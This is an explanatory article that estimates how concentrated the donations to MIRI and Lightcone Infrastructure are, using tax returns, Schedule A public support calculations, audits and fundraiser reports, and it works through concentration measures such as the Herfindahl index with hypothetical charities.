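# Measuring donor concentration at MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure from tax filings and fundraiser reports

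## The two organizations and how donor concentration is measured

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lightcone Infrastructure are charities in Berkeley, California, that work on the danger that AI systems smarter than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Both depend on donations. Donor concentration is how much of a charity's donated money comes from a few donors. Outsiders can estimate it for MIRI and Lightcone from their tax returns, published donor lists and fundraiser reports.

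MIRI is the older of the two organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had realized that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem, which researchers now call alignment. The institute took its present name in 2013, and technical research remained its main work until about 2022. Since then it has concentrated on warning the public and working out how governments could halt the race to superintelligence, as MIRI (2025) explained when it opened its first fundraiser in six years.

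Lightcone also has its origins in Yudkowsky's writing. His blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory and AI led to the community blog LessWrong, the main meeting place of what its members call the rationalist community. Lightcone runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion. It also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in downtown Berkeley that it rents out for events.

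### Effective altruism and the main funders

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where money or a career does the most good. Many of its followers began with global poverty and funded things like malaria nets. AI became a focus later. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a critical account, notes that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. Rationalists and effective altruists share members, subjects and donors, though MIRI is older than effective altruism.

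Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the largest funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a process in which invited evaluators recommend grants. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given to MIRI directly.

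It is less clear how far each of them belongs to effective altruism than who they are. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Moskovitz has publicly identified with the movement. But the label has become a poor guide to who belongs. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, went to prison for fraud in 2024, and Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, points out that the scandal led many adherents to renounce the name.

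Who pays has become a political question. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has catalogued hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin. The Bull Moose Project has since published a report that puts Coefficient Giving at the center of a "tight network of donors". Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's story about the report deceptive.

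Even if these claims are right about the field as a whole, they could be wrong about any one charity in it, so measuring donor concentration at MIRI or Lightcone requires that organization's own financial records. There is some reason to examine MIRI's, because it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

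Donor concentration also matters for a practical reason unrelated to ideology. BoardSource's *Understanding & Evaluating Your Fundraising Strategy* (2017), a toolkit for nonprofit boards, warns that many charities have faltered or closed after losing a major funder.

### The measures

The donor count is the number of distinct donors a charity reports for a fundraiser or a year. The largest-donor share is the fraction of its contributions in a stated period that came from its biggest donor. The top-five share is the fraction that came from its five biggest donors combined.

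The concentration index takes in every donor. Economists know it as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it mostly for firms' shares of a market. Write s₁, s₂, … sₙ for the shares of contributions that came from each of n donors. The index is then

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for far more than small ones. A donor who gives half the money adds 0.25 to the index, while one who gives a twentieth adds 0.0025. A charity with a single donor scores 1, and one with n equal donors scores 1/n. The reciprocal of the index, 1/H, is the effective number of donors, meaning the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

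Many official documents use percentages instead of fractions in the formula, so the scale runs to 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which comes to 2,600 points. On the 0-to-1 scale, that is 0.26, or 3.8 effective firms.

Two hypothetical charities, Tower and Meadow, illustrate what each measure detects. Each raises $1 million in a year from 101 donors. Tower receives $900,000 from one donor and $1,000 from each of the other 100. Meadow's donors all give the same amount, about $9,901.

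| Measure | Tower | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Donor count | 101 | 101 |
| Largest-donor share | 90% | 1.0% |
| Top-five share | 90.4% | 5.0% |
| Concentration index | 0.8101 | 0.0099 |
| Effective number of donors | 1.2 | 101 |

Tower's index is 0.9² + 100 × 0.001², and Meadow's is 101 × (1/101)². Both charities have 101 donors, but if each lost its largest, Tower would keep $100,000 and Meadow about $990,000. Having hundreds of supporters is therefore very little evidence that a charity could survive losing its largest donor.

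Tower's 100 small donors together add only 0.0001 to its index, which helps because charities seldom publish small gifts individually. If the largest donor gives 90 percent of the total, that share alone nearly determines the index, which must lie between 0.81 (the remaining tenth comes from countless tiny gifts) and 0.82 (it all comes from one other person). A more modest largest share leaves a wider range. At 20 percent, the index could be anything from 0.04 (25 effective donors) to 0.20 (5 effective donors), and an analyst would need much more of the donor list to narrow that down.

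None of these measures has a threshold above which a charity counts as dependent. The Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, the equivalent of about five and a half equal firms, but it uses that threshold to judge mergers. Nonprofit researchers have not established one either. They have used the index since 1991, but mainly to compare kinds of revenue, such as gifts, fees and investment income, without separating the donors within "gifts". BoardSource deliberately recommends no range. It treats reliance on a few donors as a risk that boards should acknowledge and manage, and notes that raising a dollar through mass appeals usually costs more than raising one from a major donor.

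### Which years, and a share of what

Suppose Tower's $900,000 gift comes only once, and the same 100 small donors give $1,000 each in both of the following years. Tower's largest-donor share is 90 percent in the first year and 1 percent in each of the next two. Over all three years it is 75 percent, or $900,000 out of $1.2 million. All of these figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of Tower could each quote one that supports their view. BoardSource's *Measuring Fundraising Effectiveness* recommends looking at three years. A longer period evens out irregular gifts, but it also keeps donors in the figures for some time after they have left.

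The denominator matters just as much. Total revenue includes fees, sales and investment income as well as contributions. If Tower also earned $1 million in fees, its big donor would account for 45 percent of revenue but still 90 percent of contributions. The choice affects Lightcone most, because its event income in 2025 was about as large as its donations. Most of that income goes to the cost of running the venue, so a share of total revenue would understate the importance of the donors who keep LessWrong online. Contributions are the better base for measuring their importance.

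A third possible base is spending, which BoardSource uses in its Dependency Quotient. The quotient divides the five largest donors' gifts by the charity's spending over the same period. In BoardSource's example, over three years, five donors gave $250,000 to a charity that spent $1 million, so the charity would have to replace 25 percent of its budget if all five left. Five is a convention, and BoardSource invites users to adjust it.

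A charity that relies on reserves, as MIRI has for years, can receive and spend very different amounts in the same year. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced an anonymous gift worth $15.6 million. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Counting donations by date of receipt makes this donor dominant in 2021 and absent afterward, but measured by spending, the donor could have covered up to 46 percent of MIRI's $5.4 million in costs in 2022. The $5.6 million available from 2025 equals 79 percent of the roughly $7.1 million that MIRI expected to spend that year.

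A high share from one donor also suggests less dependence on that donor when a charity has large reserves. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it because it held just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). In a year without a fundraiser, one medium-sized gift can make up much of a charity's income, even if its reserves leave it under little pressure from any donor.

### Who counts as one donor

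A matching pledge is a funder's promise to add money in proportion to what other donors give, up to a limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which names Tallinn as the funder of the round, gives the example of a $100,000 pledge at a rate of 2x. The charity receives $2 for every $1 it raises elsewhere, and the pledge reaches its limit once outside donors have given $50,000.

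If a funder matches Meadow's $1 million dollar for dollar, the donor count rises from 101 to 102 and the funder supplies half of the new total. The concentration index rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, and the effective number of donors falls from 101 to 4. If the funder instead gives 25 cents per dollar, its share is 20 percent and the effective number is about 22. SFF listed these two rates in 2025, 1x for MIRI and 0.25x for Lightcone.

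It makes more sense to count the matching funder as a single donor than to leave the match out, because one person provides the money and can decline to renew the pledge. But the match depends on other people's gifts, and SFF's stated aims for its pledges include making recipients more independent, so it also makes sense to give the share without the match as a second figure.

A similar problem arises whenever an analyst has to decide which gifts belong together. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman-Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, compare an organization with revenue streams of $1, $49 and $50 to one with streams of $25, $25 and $50. If the two smaller streams in each are merged, both organizations score 0.50. If they are kept separate, the scores are 0.49 and 0.375. They warn that merging loses information. Merging donors is still right when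 one person decides on all the gifts, as when Tallinn gives both directly and through SFF, but not when the donors are merely unknown to the analyst. MIRI's donor count treats all anonymous donors as one to simplify the records, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That makes the count too low, and treating the anonymous total as one person's gift would make the measured concentration too high.

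Two legal arrangements make it hard to tell who gave or received a donation. One is the donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends grants. The sponsor is the legal giver, so two unrelated donors who use the same sponsor can look like one, and a person who gives through two sponsors can be counted twice.

In fiscal sponsorship, one charity receives and reports money for a project that has no charity status of its own. The charity's reported contributions can therefore include money it cannot use for its own work. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone itself. It also named Lightcone as the receiving charity for four grants to outside researchers and projects, worth another $1.2 million. MIRI was likewise to receive half of a $593,000 grant on behalf of the Eisenstat Research Program.

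## What Form 990 shows and hides about donors

Most larger US charities must file Form 990 every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Completed returns are generally open to the public, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025). A charity must keep its three latest returns available at its office even if it also posts them online, as the accounting firm EY (2026) notes. It is easier to download returns from the free database of nonprofit tax filings run by the news organization ProPublica, whose page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* links to MIRI's returns as far back as 2001.

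Form 990 lists a charity's officers, its highest-paid employees and their pay, but the public copy does not have to name any donors. Readers must infer what they can about donors from totals and one calculation in Schedule A.

### Total contributions in Part VIII

In Part VIII of the form, the statement of revenue, the charity splits its contributions into federated campaigns (joint appeals such as United Way), membership dues, fundraising events, related organizations, government grants and "all other contributions", and totals them on line 1h. A separate line gives the value of noncash gifts, such as shares or cryptocurrency.

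MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) lists the year's entire $595,907 in contributions under "all other contributions", a category that could hold one gift or several thousand. Line 1h still supplies the denominator of the largest-donor share, but the numerator has to come from another source.

### The 2 percent cap in Schedule A

A charity uses Schedule A to show that it is a public charity and not a private foundation, the legal category for charities typically funded by one family or company. MIRI, like many charities that depend on donations, does this in Part II, which covers the current year and the four before it.

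Money from an individual, a company or a private foundation counts as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over the period. *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a guide from the pro bono law firm Public Counsel, gives the example of a charity with $100,000 in total support, which can count only the first $2,000 of a donor's gift.

Write G for the five-year total of gifts (line 4, which can also include some government support) and T for total support (line 11), which is G plus investment income, rents and similar receipts. The threshold t is 0.02 × T. For every donor who gave more than t over the five years, the charity works out the amount above t. The sum of these amounts is the excess, E, which goes on line 5. The public support percentage is then

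P = (G − E) / T

T leaves out fees for work that furthers the charity's mission and gains from selling assets, so it can be much smaller than total revenue. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) treat a donor, the donor's spouse, certain other relatives and companies the donor controls as one person.

The hypothetical charities Tower and Meadow show how the formula works over five years. Tower's 100 small donors and all of Meadow's donors repeat their gifts every year. Tower's $900,000 donor gives either every year or only once.

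| Five-year figures | Tower, large gift every year | Tower, large gift once | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total support (T) | $5,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Threshold (t) | $100,000 | $28,000 | $100,000 |
| Largest donor's total | $4,500,000 | $900,000 | $49,505 |
| Excess on line 5 (E) | $4,400,000 | $872,000 | $0 |
| Public support (G − E) | $600,000 | $528,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Public support percentage (P) | 12% | 37.7% | 100% |

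A high percentage rules out extreme dependence on one capped donor, but it is weak evidence of a broad base because it is not the share of money that came from small donors. Fifty donors who each gave exactly 2 percent would produce a figure of 100 percent, and 17 equal donors would produce 34 percent.

### The tests and what failing them means

A charity passes the main test if its public support percentage is at least 33⅓ percent. A charity that passes in one year is also treated as passing in the next, so it fails only after two consecutive years below that threshold. In the table, Tower passes if its large donor gave once, even though that donor supplied 64 percent of the five-year total.

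A charity that gets between 10 percent and one third of its total support from the public can still qualify as publicly supported based on its "facts and circumstances". It has to explain, among other things, whether it continuously solicits money from the public, has a board that represents broad public interests and serves the public directly. Tower would have to make this case if its donor gave $900,000 every year.

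A charity that fails both tests can try Part III of the schedule, which has a different one-third test. Part III counts fees for mission-related work along with gifts, and it limits investment and unrelated business income to a third of support. It has no 2 percent cap on gifts. Instead, the charity subtracts everything it received from "disqualified persons", a category that includes substantial contributors and its own managers.

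If no other category of public charity fits either, the organization becomes a private foundation. It pays tax on its investment income, and its donors face tighter limits on their deductions. It must also file Form 990-PF, which makes the names of its large donors public. Donors who value their anonymity therefore have their own reason to want the organization to remain a public charity.

A charity in its first five years does not have to report its public support percentage or pass the public support tests. The IRS advises it to do the calculation privately, to avoid finding out in its sixth year that it falls short.

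### Gifts that escape the cap

Grants from governments count in full as public support, and so do grants from charities that are publicly supported under the Part II rules. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund is often such a charity, so one wealthy person's gift can count as public support if it passes through a sponsor. If Tower's donor gives $900,000 every year through a publicly supported sponsor, Tower's percentage rises from 12 to 100, although the same person still chooses where the money goes.

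A charity can exclude an "unusual grant" from both the numerator and the denominator of the calculation, as EY (2025) explains in an account of an IRS ruling. The IRS describes these grants as substantial gifts or bequests from disinterested persons. The charity's publicly supported nature must have attracted the gift, and the amount must be unusual, unexpected, and large enough to endanger the charity's status.

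Excluding an unusual grant can change the percentage greatly. Suppose Tower's large donor gives $2 million once, while the small donors give their usual $1,000 a year. Tower's five-year percentage is 22% with the gift included. If the gift qualifies as an unusual grant, the percentage is 100%, because each remaining donor gave $5,000 of the remaining $500,000, which is below the threshold.

An unusual grant still appears in Part VIII for the year the charity recorded it, so a reader can look for one by comparing a year's total contributions with the same year's column in Schedule A. For 2021, ProPublica shows $25.8 million in contributions to MIRI, while the Schedule A column shows $5.3 million. The gap is consistent with the exclusion of one or more very large gifts. Charities are also supposed to list the amount of each unusual grant, without the giver's name, in Part VI of Schedule A.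 That list could directly provide the numerator for the largest donor's share.

### What line 5 implies about the largest donor

The charity keeps a list of the donors counted on line 5 in its own records, and the IRS warns it not to file the list with the return. The total on line 5 still limits what the list can contain.

E is the sum of the amounts each capped donor gave above the threshold t, so no capped donor gave more than E + t over the five years. If E is zero, none of them gave more than 2 percent of total support.

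The number of donors above the threshold also has a limit. Each of them adds exactly t to public support, which is G − E. If there are k such donors, k × t cannot exceed G − E, so

k ≤ (G − E) / t = 50 × P

with P as a fraction. A charity that reports 40 percent public support can have at most 20 donors above the threshold. The largest of them must account for at least an equal share of the excess, so that donor gave at least t + E/k, where k is the highest number allowed.

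These limits can be far apart. When Tower's donor gives every year, E is $4.4 million and P is 0.12, so between one and six donors exceeded the threshold, and the largest gave between $833,333 and $4.5 million, or 17 to 90 percent of the total. The true figure is 90 percent, but every total in Tower's calculation would be the same if six donors had each given a sixth of the money. A reader of Schedule A could therefore tell that Tower depends on very few people, but not whether it depends on a single donor.

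A worked example in the Schedule A instructions allows another check. The invented charity has a threshold of $12,000, so its total support is $600,000. Six donors exceeded the threshold: XYZ Foundation gave $80,000, and the other five gave between $16,000 and $30,000 each. Their combined excess is $127,000, and the public would see only that sum. From it, a reader could calculate that no capped donor gave more than $139,000, or 23 percent of total support, whereas XYZ, the largest donor, actually gave 13 percent.

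Line 5 also limits the concentration index if all support consists of gifts subject to the cap. Let e be E/T. A donor whose share is 0.02 + x adds (0.02 + x)² to the index, which is never less than 0.08x, because the difference between the two is (0.02 − x)². Summing over all the donors above the threshold gives a minimum of 0.08e. The index is highest if one donor accounts for the whole excess and everyone else gave 2 percent. Together, these limits are

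0.08e ≤ H ≤ (0.02 + e)² + 0.02 × (0.98 − e)

In the IRS example, e is 0.212, so the index is between 0.017 and 0.069. The effective number of donors is therefore between about 14 and 59, which rules out dependence on one or two people.

These limits apply only to donors subject to the cap. A government agency, the sponsor of a donor-advised fund or the giver of an unusual grant could have given far more than E + t. The limits also cover five years combined. Subtracting last year's line 5 from this year's does not isolate the new large gifts, because the oldest year drops out of the calculation and the threshold changes.

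### Schedule B and its public copy

Schedule B is the list of large contributors that a charity sends to the IRS. It must generally include everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. A charity that passes the one-third test lists only those whose gifts also exceeded 2 percent of that year's contributions. In an example from the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity that received $700,000 in contributions can leave out someone who gave $11,000, because 2 percent of the total is $14,000.

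Governments and other charities appear on this list too, so a large grant from a donor-advised fund is listed under the name of the charity that sponsors the fund. Charities like MIRI must give the IRS each listed donor's name and address, so the IRS may know who a donor is even if the public does not. A charity may write "anonymous" only if it does not know who the donor is.

The public copy can omit contributors' names and addresses, but the same instructions require a charity to disclose the amounts, along with descriptions of noncash gifts, unless the information "clearly identifies the contributor". The underlying Treasury regulation, which LegalFix reproduces, is more protective of donors because it exempts an amount if disclosure "can reasonably be expected to identify any contributor". A charity could plausibly rely on this exemption if a donor had already announced a gift of the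 same size.

A Schedule B with only the names removed would be the best tax record for measuring concentration. Dividing its largest amount by line 1h would give the largest donor's share for the year, at least if no one had split their giving among several legal entities. The remaining amounts would allow a close estimate of the concentration index, since each unlisted donor's share would usually be 2 percent or less. But public copies online may not include the schedule. The 2024 return on MIRI's website omits it, so anyone who wanted the amounts would have to ask MIRI or the IRS.

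### State demands for donor lists

California used to require charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general the same Schedule B they sent to the IRS, including donors' names. Two conservative nonprofits, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, sued, arguing that the requirement would deter donors, who had reason to fear harassment if their names became public.

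In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that California violated the First Amendment's protection of free association by requiring charities to give the state their Schedule Bs, which list major donors. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its purpose, even when the purpose is as important as policing charity fraud. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations in California each year, but the state had rarely used their donor lists to start an investigation. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on its website. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Court had struck down the rule for every charity without evidence that most donors faced any danger.

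The ruling left the federal requirement in place, so the IRS still receives the names. Outside researchers lost little, because California was supposed to keep its copies confidential, but the ruling removed the risk of another leak. That matters for MIRI, which lists California, Georgia and Massachusetts as the states where it must file a copy of its return. The IRS tells charities to leave Schedule B out of such copies unless the state specifically requires it, since a state might publish it by mistake.

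### Tracing gifts from the giver's return

A private foundation must name its grantees on Form 990-PF, with the amount and purpose of each grant, even though the recipient can withhold this information. ProPublica's database includes these returns, and many are also available as machine-readable files, so a reader can search foundations' grant lists for MIRI or Lightcone.

Tracing one donor's grants can considerably tighten the limits from line 5. In the IRS example, suppose XYZ is a private foundation whose returns show $80,000 in grants to the charity over the five years. Of that, $68,000 is above the $12,000 cap, which leaves $59,000 of the excess on line 5 for all other capped donors. None of them can have given more than $59,000 + $12,000 = $71,000, so XYZ must be the largest capped donor, even though the charity never named it.

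On Schedule I of Form 990, public charities also name US organizations that received more than $5,000 from them. A donor-advised fund's sponsor may therefore report a grant to MIRI, but its return does not have to identify the person who recommended the grant.

A charity and the foundation that funds it do not always report the same figures for a grant. A charity that uses accrual accounting records the present value of a multiyear grant when the funder commits to it, while the foundation may report the payments year by year. A $3 million grant paid over three years could appear as one large contribution on the charity's return and as three $1 million payments on the foundation's returns.

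Individuals do not publish their tax returns, so a gift from a personal bank account or cryptocurrency wallet does not appear in any public filing by the donor. Outsiders depend on what the donor or the charity chooses to announce about those gifts.

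## MIRI's tax filings from 2010 to 2024

MIRI received $61.6 million in contributions from 2010 to 2024, 42 percent of it in 2021. The yearly figures below are from ProPublica, except for the 2025 row, which is from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Contributions as a share of spending |
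|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 117% |
| 2011 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 69% |
| 2012 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 2013 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 189% |
| 2014 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 131% |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 96% |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 129% |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 7.65 | 275% |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 | 151% |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 75% |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 99% |
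| 2021 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 379% |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 30% |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 17% |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 9% |
| 2025 (audit) | 2.29 | 7.66 | 12.37 | 30% |

Until 2016 MIRI was a small charity that spent most of what it raised. Contributions more than doubled in 2017 and stayed above $4.5 million a year through 2020, but spending grew faster and overtook them in 2019. In 2021 contributions reached $25.8 million, nearly four times what MIRI spent that year. By 2024 they had fallen to $595,907, the lowest in the table.

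Averaging over three years, as BoardSource recommends, does not smooth out the swings in MIRI's contributions. MIRI received $37.9 million in contributions in 2019–2021 and $3.4 million in 2022–2024, so a donor who gave $1 million in each period would account for 3 percent of the total in the first and 29 percent in the second.

The choice between contributions and total revenue hardly mattered for MIRI until recently. Contributions made up at least 95 percent of its revenue in every year from 2015 to 2021. In 2024 they made up only 39 percent, because MIRI earned $619,340 in interest and dividends, slightly more than it received in contributions.

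The returns contain very little about the number of donors, except in Schedule M, where a charity reports noncash gifts and can state how many it received. MIRI's 2018 return, as reproduced by the filing-data site Civic Intelligence, lists 139 noncash gifts totaling $208,943, an average of about $1,500. That suggests a fairly large number of small donors, though one person can make several gifts, and these gifts made up less than 4 percent of the year's contributions.

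### Is the 2025 return out?

ProPublica's list of MIRI's returns ends with 2024. MIRI signed that return on November 7, 2025, and its 2018 return on November 13, 2019, both close to the deadline for charities that take the usual six-month extension. With the same extension, the 2025 return was due in mid-November 2026, so MIRI may have filed it even though it hasn't appeared in the public databases.

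The audit is an adequate substitute for most purposes. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page already links to it, and in earlier years the gifts and grants in the audits add up to the contributions on Form 990 to within a dollar. Spending differs a little between the two, partly because the audits include the value of donated office space. But an audit has no Schedule A, so the 2024 return is still the latest with a public support percentage.

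MIRI's next Schedule A could look quite different even if its donors behave the same way. It will cover 2021 to 2025, so it will drop the $7.6 million from 2020 and add the $2.3 million from 2025. If MIRI counts 2021 as it did before, the cap it applies to a donor's gifts will fall from about $361,000 to roughly $260,000.

### The 2024 Schedule A

MIRI's *Form 990* for 2024 reports these totals for 2020 to 2024, in the notation used earlier:

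- Gifts counted: G = $16,327,484
- Total support: T = $18,068,990
- Excess over the cap, on line 5: E = $4,378,600

The public support percentage is therefore

P = (16,327,484 − 4,378,600) / 18,068,990 = 66.13%

That is about twice the one third MIRI needs to pass the main test. The $1.7 million difference between T and G is interest, dividends and similar income.

The threshold t is 2 percent of total support, or $361,380. No capped donor can have given more than the excess E plus t, which is $4,739,980, or 29 percent of the counted gifts. At most 50 × 0.6613, or 33, donors can have given more than the threshold. If 33 donors had shared the excess equally, each would have given $494,065. The largest capped donor therefore gave between 3 and 29 percent of the counted gifts.

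The same figures put limits on the concentration index. The threshold is 2.2 percent and the excess is 26.8 percent when both are measured against gifts instead of total support. The earlier formulas give a minimum index of 4 × 0.022 × 0.268 = 0.024 and a maximum of 0.290² + 0.022 × 0.710 = 0.100. Within these limits, MIRI would have had between 10 and 42 effective donors.

At face value, this suggests the charity has a reasonably broad donor base. There are two reasons to be cautious, apart from the gifts that the schedule excludes.

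These limits assume the cap applied to every gift, but money from the sponsor of a donor-advised fund can be exempt. At least one capped donor must have contributed $361,380 to the $11.9 million of public support, but a single uncapped source could have supplied the remaining $11.6 million, or 71 percent of the counted gifts. So 29 percent is a ceiling only for donors who gave directly or through a private foundation.

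The other is the age of the gifts. MIRI received 79 percent of the counted money in 2020 and 2021, so the percentage on the 2024 return mostly reflects who supported MIRI three or four years earlier.

The age of the gifts also explains most of the change from 74.27 percent on the previous year's return, which covered 2019 to 2023. If that return used the same yearly amounts, total support was about $21.6 million and the excess about $4.25 million. One year later, the excess was only 3 percent higher, but total support was $3.5 million lower because the $4.5 million of gifts from 2019 had dropped out and only $0.6 million from 2024 had replaced it. The percentage would have fallen to 66.8 even if the excess had not changed, so the drop is not a sign that large donors gave more in 2024.

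### The missing $20.5 million

The table below compares each column of the 2024 Schedule A with that year's own return.

| Year | Contributions on that year's return | Counted in the 2024 Schedule A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,629,217 | $0 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $5,307,865 | $20,463,456 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,593,505 | $5,052 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,200,992 | $0 |
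| 2024 | $595,907 | $595,905 | $2 |
| Total | $36,795,994 | $16,327,484 | $20,468,510 |

Four of the columns match almost exactly, so a general difference in accounting methods is unlikely. In the fifth, MIRI left out 79 percent of what it had received, probably because it treated one or more gifts as unusual grants. This is an inference, since Part VI of the 2024 schedule, where MIRI could have explained the omission, is blank. The 2021 return may list the excluded amounts.

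MIRI's audits make the inference much stronger. The anonymous $15.6 million gift of 2021 came with a spending limit of $2.5 million a year through 2024, and the audits list money with that kind of time restriction as a separate balance. *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) gives that balance as $11,085,297 at the end of 2022 and $8,585,297 at the end of 2023. *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) gives it as $6,085,297 at the end of 2024. The balance fell by exactly $2.5 million each year, as the gift's terms would suggest.

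Adding the four yearly installments back to the 2024 balance gives $16,085,297, the value at which MIRI recorded the gift. This is about half a million dollars more than MIRI announced, which a change in the price of donated cryptocurrency could explain. Subtracting $16,085,297 from the missing $20,463,456 leaves $4,378,159, exactly the value MIRI announced in 2021 for a donation from Vitalik Buterin. The missing sum is therefore almost certainly these two gifts. The line 5 excess of $4,378,600 is a different figure, apparently similar only by coincidence.

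Adding the $20,463,456 back into the calculation shows how much the exclusion matters. The simplest version keeps the old line 5 excess and adds only the new donors' excess, assuming that they gave nothing else in the five years. The last column shows the result if a single donor had given the whole sum, contrary to the evidence from the audits.

| | As filed | Restored, two donors | Restored, one donor |
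|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts (G) | $16,327,484 | $36,790,940 | $36,790,940 |
| Total support (T) | $18,068,990 | $38,532,446 | $38,532,446 |
| Threshold (t) | $361,380 | $770,649 | $770,649 |
| Excess (E) | $4,378,600 | $23,300,758 | $24,071,407 |
| Public support (G − E) | $11,948,884 | $13,490,182 | $12,719,533 |
| Public support percentage (P) | 66.1% | 35.0% | 33.0% |

MIRI would narrowly pass the one-third test with two donors and narrowly fail it with one. It would not have lost its public charity status by failing in a single year.

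The old excess would shrink, because the threshold more than doubles and up to $409,269 more of each capped donor's money would count as public support. If at least 11 donors had shared the old excess fairly evenly, all of it would become public support and the percentage would be 46. If the two large donors were also the only ones already above the threshold, the percentage would be 33.1. MIRI's public support percentage with every gift included is therefore between 33 and 46, compared with the 66 it reported.

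The effect on the measures of concentration is even larger. The anonymous gift alone is 44 percent of the $36.8 million that MIRI received over the five years, above the 29 percent ceiling calculated from Schedule A. Together, the two gifts raise the concentration index to at least 0.205, which means at most 4.9 effective donors, compared with the minimum of 10 suggested by the Schedule A that MIRI filed.

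These gifts seem to be the kind the exclusion was written for, so none of this implies that MIRI did anything improper. But the exclusion makes the public support percentage a poor guide to donor concentration when concentration is highest. The contributions on each year's return are a better starting point for measuring how much MIRI owes to its largest donors, and the 66 percent is not good evidence of a broad donor base.

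### Gifts received and money spent

From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in contributions, enough to cover 18 percent of the spending. Its net assets fell by $14.4 million over the same period, equal to another 77 percent, and investment returns and minor income covered the rest. The investments lost $2.1 million in 2022 and gained $3.0 million over the next two years.

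MIRI had added about two thirds of these reserves in 2021. Its revenue that year exceeded its spending by $18.75 million, nearly the same as the $18.72 million it spent over the next three years. MIRI held much of the money in cash, which fell from $17.2 million at the end of 2021 to $2.2 million at the end of 2024. In 2025 it started selling investments on a larger scale, raising $5.7 million.

The low contributions are weak evidence that donors had lost interest, because MIRI was hardly asking for money. In its 2024 year-end update, MIRI wrote that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. It said it had not needed more money for some time because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had decided to scale back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. It spent $22,430 on fundraising in 2024, or about a third of 1 percent of its budget.

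The small totals for these years overstate what donors gave for MIRI's own work. The audits list gifts restricted to a purpose separately from gifts MIRI could use freely. In 2023, $921,000 of the $1.2 million in contributions was restricted, and the year's fund balances show that all of it was for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI whose money MIRI held. In 2024, $310,000 of the $596,000 was restricted, almost certainly for AI Impacts again. That leaves about $280,000 in 2023 and $286,000 in 2024 for MIRI itself, roughly 4 percent of its spending in each year.

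This makes the largest-donor share for a single year close to meaningless. If one funder had given the entire $310,000 in 2024, it would have supplied 52 percent of MIRI's contributions. That share would overstate MIRI's dependence on the funder, because the money would have equaled less than 5 percent of MIRI's spending and would have been for a different project.

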